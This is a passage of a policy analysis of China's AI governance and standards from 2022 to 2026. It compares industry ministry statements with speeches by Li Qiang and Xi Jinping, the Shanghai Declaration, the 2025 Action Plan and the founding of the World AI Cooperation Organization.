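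The guideline is the closest thing to a detailed version of Xu's plan. It divides the industry into a foundation of computing, algorithms and data, then frameworks, models and applications. It calls for standards including a unified programming interface for AI chips, requirements for adapting chips to frameworks, and tests of how well the two work together. It also covers large models, robots, and the use of AI at each stage of manufacturing, from design to customer service.

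Safety and governance come last of the seven parts and take up about a page. The safety standards are to cover the whole life of a system, including:

- the security of data, algorithms, models and networks
- safety testing and the management of safety within companies
- labels that identify AI-generated content
- the safety of finished products and applications

The governance standards cover robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual), reliability, and whether people can trace how a system reached a result. They also cover ethics, with methods for assessing fairness, explaining a system's decisions and conducting ethical reviews.

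This gives 安全 far more content than Jin's 2022 address did, as the list includes both defence against attackers and faults in the AI itself. But the guideline only lists subjects, and does not specify how often a model may fail a test or what should happen to one that does. The safety part also does not mention keeping highly capable systems under human control. Planned standards for software agents that act on their own come under key technologies instead.

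Dong Jian, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, took a more ambitious view, telling state television in an interview republished by Huanqiu that safety standards would draw technical "red lines" and that standards set the threshold for entering a market. Some standards do, because Chinese law makes certain national standards mandatory, and officials were then preparing two of these on the data that connected cars collect. Other national standards, and all industry standards, are only recommendations, but they become red lines if a regulator or a large customer insists on them.

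This happened with content labelling. Since September 2025, companies have had to follow a mandatory national standard when they label text, images, sound and video as AI-generated. Labels are easy to specify and check, which helps. Fairness and explainability are much harder to turn into a pass-or-fail test for products.

As of early December 2026 it is unclear whether the ministry has met its three targets, and meeting them would be little evidence of safety. A company can promote a standard by holding a training course, and Chinese experts can help draft an international standard without getting what they want. The fifty new standards may come from any of the seven parts, so CAICT's two standards on the definition of the AI industry could count as much towards the total as a method for testing whether a model is safe.

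## July 2024 to July 2026: Li Qiang's speeches and China's governance announcements

China had presented its ideas on AI governance to other governments twice before Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference. In October 2023, at a Beijing forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme, Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. This short statement of principles holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, that AI should always stay under human control, and that countries should discuss an international governing body within the United Nations.

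On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), and the United States supported it. Such resolutions are not binding, but this one gave Li a diplomatic success to cite three days later.

### Li's speech and the Shanghai Declaration

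*Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of Li's speech, contains three proposals. Li first asked countries to cooperate on innovation through joint research, cross-border data flows, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains. He then called for inclusive development, meaning help for poorer countries and cheap AI services for small firms and the public. Third, he called for joint governance, with governments coordinating their strategies, rules and technical standards and setting up an international mechanism open to all. The purpose was to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" and in line with human interests and values.

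The first proposal was clearly aimed at the United States, although the summary does not name the country. Free trade in equipment would include the AI chips and chipmaking machines that the US government was keeping from China. Li also said that AI raised new challenges in law, security, employment and ethics, but the summary gives no examples.

Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, released the declaration at the same ceremony, as China Daily reported. Its English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), covers development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. The risks in it include:

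- theft, leaks and illegal collection of personal data
- hacking and malware
- the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation
- the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals
- effects on employment

Most of these are things that people might do with AI. They don't include the danger that a system might escape human control, though the drafters asked for technology that people can review, monitor and trace, and for "human decision-making and supervision" when AI is used to guard against risks. China's diplomats knew of the danger. Eight months earlier, their government had joined the Bletchley Declaration, which was issued at a British summit on AI safety and warned of "unintended issues of control".

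The Shanghai Declaration is not binding. It uses strong verbs, such as "agree", "resolve" and "decide", but doesn't identify the "we" who are agreeing. It has no list of signatories, no deadlines and no body to check compliance. It leaves each country to write laws "in light of their national conditions", and it closes with the hope of "positive responses" from governments, scientists and companies.

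### The two meanings of "safe and controllable"

Chinese officials use "safe and controllable" (安全可控) and its variants in two largely unrelated senses. One describes technology whose supply China controls, so that no foreign government can cut it off. The other describes AI that people can direct and stop. A model that runs on Huawei's chips but doesn't follow instructions would be controllable only in the first sense.

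The industry ministry's plan for AI in manufacturing, issued with seven other departments in January 2026, illustrates the supply sense. In the translation carried by Zhitongcaijing's financial news report *Eight departments*, the departments aim for "safe and reliable supply" of key AI technologies by 2027. The translation uses "reliable" rather than "controllable", but the meaning is clear from the technologies listed, which include high-end chips for training models, AI servers, fast connections between machines and cloud operating systems.

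In his 2024 speech, Li used "controllable" to mean under human control, since he linked the word with the interests and values of mankind. The Shanghai Declaration's passage on human supervision expresses the same idea.

Rebecca Arcesati, who works on Chinese technology at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, notes in *Forum* that "control" can also refer to political control or cybersecurity. She was one of five specialists whom Stanford University's DigiChina project asked about the 2026 conference.

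MIIT's statements mostly fit the supply sense. Jin's closest known wording, "independently controllable, safe, and reliable" in his February 2024 article, referred to supply chains. There is no record of him using "safe and controllable" at the conference in either sense. His former ministry has since moved some way towards the second sense. The 2026 plan includes safety tests for self-driving cars and a system of registration, identity checks and access limits, apparently for AI agents. Such a system would help people find out what an agent is doing and shut it out of a network.

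### How Jin's remarks compare with the premier's

Any comparison of Jin's and Li's speeches is uneven. Jin spoke before ChatGPT was released, and Li spoke 22 months after Jin, when governments around the world were discussing the dangers of large models. Both speeches are known only from summaries, and Jin's is summarized much more briefly.

Li and Jin said nearly the same thing about growth. Both called AI a driving force for technology and industry. Li also wanted small firms to have cheap AI services, and Jin's 2024 article includes a similar idea.

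Jin and Li differ more on risk. Jin used the formula about coordinating development and safety, and the report of his address mentions no specific danger. Li named four areas of concern but didn't elaborate on any of them. The dangers Jin discussed in his article and interview were to China's industry.

There is no record of Jin discussing standards at the conference, but his ministry's guideline from that week fits Li's call for countries to align their technical standards. Li treated standards as part of governance, and the ministry also saw them as a way to get Chinese chips and software working together.

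Jin and Li differ most in tone on international cooperation. Jin promised cooperation in 2022, but in his 2024 article he complained of American suppression. Li made largely the same complaint when he asked for free trade in equipment and an "open, fair and non-discriminatory" environment. Jin was addressing Chinese officials and newspaper readers, while Li was speaking to foreign guests whose support he wanted.

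### The 2025 Action Plan

Jin had left office by the time the conference next met. Li Qiang spoke again on 26 July 2025, and Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the official summary. His three proposals addressed the same topics as before: wider access to AI, cooperation on innovation, and joint governance. He was clearer about human control, saying that humanity should harness and control AI however the technology evolves. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters probably in Shanghai.

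The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Most of its thirteen points concern development, including data centres, clean energy, shared datasets, open-source software and the use of AI in public services. The tenth point, on safety, calls for risk assessments, a testing system, rules that vary with the level of risk, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. It also calls for investment in making AI easier to interpret. The plan supports a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments, both of which the General Assembly set up a month later.

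This safety programme is fuller than the 2024 declaration's, but the plan is equally voluntary. The evening before, scientists in Shanghai had asked for much more. Their Shanghai Consensus, which the Nobel laureate and deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton helped prepare, called on developers to submit to outside assessment before deploying a model and to tell the government if a model could help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon. It also called for international "red lines" that inspectors could verify. The Action Plan has no such thresholds and doesn't specify what a government should do if a model fails a test.

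The White House had published its own AI plan days earlier. As Geopolitechs points out, both governments wanted more innovation, infrastructure and open-source development. The American plan emphasised US leadership in setting standards, while the Chinese one made the United Nations the main channel and prioritised helping developing countries.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's proposal became a treaty within a year. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, along with representatives of 28 other countries, but the United States did not sign. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that is to promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along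 with 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sent representatives to a second signing on 31 July. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November. Three days later, according to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China would work to get it running. The organisation therefore exists formally, with a seat in Shanghai and a growing membership, but has yet to start work.

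The agreement covers the organisation's functions, structure, membership and decision-making procedure. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the plans, lists three areas of work: training and technical help for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the United Nations' role in governance. Xinhua also reports an assurance that membership will place no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That makes joining easy, but it also suggests that the organisation will have little power to stop a member from building or selling a dangerous system.

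Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls the organisation an attempt to compete with the United States over governance and to push poorer countries towards Chinese AI. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, which had little success, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in it. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that Beijing would respect diversity in AI where its own politics were at stake. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to avoid depending on Chinese ones.

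The argument dates back to the 2025 proposal. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Outlook Business' explainer on the proposal, presents the organisation as a challenge to American influence over the rules. The magazine also reported that Li Qiang had warned of an AI "monopoly", a word that does not appear in the official summary of his speech.

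China replies that AI should belong to everyone. In June 2026 the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said AI was neither the exclusive domain of major countries nor a field for confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Her colleague Lin Jian, in remarks translated on Webull (2026), said China had always wanted AI to be governed within the UN framework. Members of the organisation remain free to cooperate with other countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said every nation needed a seat at the table.

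These answers deal with the charge that China is building a closed bloc, but they don't really address Schaefer's point. A country can be free to buy AI from anyone and still end up dependent on the one supplier that offers training, cheap models and data centres together. For a government that can't afford American systems, though, that dependence may be worth accepting. China can gain influence while the members also get real benefits.

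### Xi's speech and the ministry in 2026

Xi attended the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. His address, published as Xi's *Full text* (2026), repeats much of what Li Qiang had said in the two previous years. Xi asked for open innovation, common rules and standards, a strong role for the United Nations and help for developing countries. He objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American restrictions. His new offers included 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries.

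Xi gave safety more attention than Li had. In both of his speeches, Li covered it under governance, the last of three proposals. Xi made it the second of four points and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he asked for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

The 2023 initiative already included the demand for human control, but the reference to losing it was new. Arcesati considers this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had raised the subject in January, when discussing future technologies in general. His distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may show concern about flaws in the models themselves, but Arcesati finds no clear sign that China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worries about systems with the wrong goals.

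Two MIIT leaders made public statements that week. At the main forum, Vice-Minister Ke Jixin called for more capable robots that could meet industry's needs. He also promised faster work on key standards, a pilot scheme for AI ethics reviews, and high-performance open-source models for the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. The minister, Li Lecheng, called AI a common asset of humanity and said that China must protect developing countries' right to use it. He also offered to help build "a governance framework with broad consensus", according to *Nation's AI-related tech continues to burgeon* (Ma and Yin, 2026).

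Li Lecheng's last phrase is almost exactly the one Li Qiang had used in 2024. The industry ministry had thus adopted the premier's language on global governance, which does not appear in the reports of Jin's address. Ke's ethics scheme was also a new subject for an MIIT speaker at the conference. The ministry's message had otherwise hardly changed since 2022, with industry first and safety in a supporting role. Neither Li Lecheng nor Ke is reported to have mentioned loss of control, although Xi raised it on the day Ke spoke.

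### A division of work, or a lower priority?

Jin's silence on the risks that Li Qiang and Xi discussed might reflect a division of work, with the minister responsible for industry and the premier for international affairs. The way China runs its AI diplomacy supports this. The foreign ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) records that the ministry's AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, explained the country's governance policy to the press before the 2026 conference. The day after the signing, the state planning agency and the foreign ministry held a meeting with the new organisation's members. Its agenda included practical cooperation between industries, which MIIT might have handled, but Sina's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026) lists only those two bodies as hosts. A vice-minister of science had represented China at the Bletchley summit in 2023.

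This explanation works for 2024 and later but not for Jin's address in September 2022. Li Qiang was still party secretary of Shanghai then, Xi's initiative was a year away, and no premier was there to cover international issues. Jin could also have said more about ethics and security, since his predecessor had raised both in a speech that June.

Alternatively, safety may have mattered less to the industry ministry. Safety comes last in the 2024 standards guideline, and Jin wrote about it mainly as a matter of industrial security. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, recalls that safety used to come near the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI or get a brief, dutiful mention. She thinks decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and took more interest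 once the models caught up. If she is right, the way Jin's address treated safety had more to do with when he gave it than with his ministry's priorities.

MIIT has also put safety ahead of sales where it had the power. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance seconds before it crashed. The next month, the ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous driving and tightened its control over software updates to cars already on the road. Jin no longer ran the ministry by then, so the decision doesn't show his views, but it is evidence that MIIT was not indifferent to safety. Its officials were used to dealing with faulty products, so a car crash was a much more familiar problem to them than a model escaping human control.

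None of the specialists in the DigiChina forum discusses Jin or compares his ministry with the premier. On the available evidence, timing best explains the 2022 address, and the division of work explains most of the difference from 2024 onwards. The ministry may also have cared less than other departments about the risks of advanced models, but speeches written for a trade fair aren't enough to show whether it did. Much better evidence would be its internal budgets, or a case in which it had to decide what to do about a promising model that had failed a safety test.
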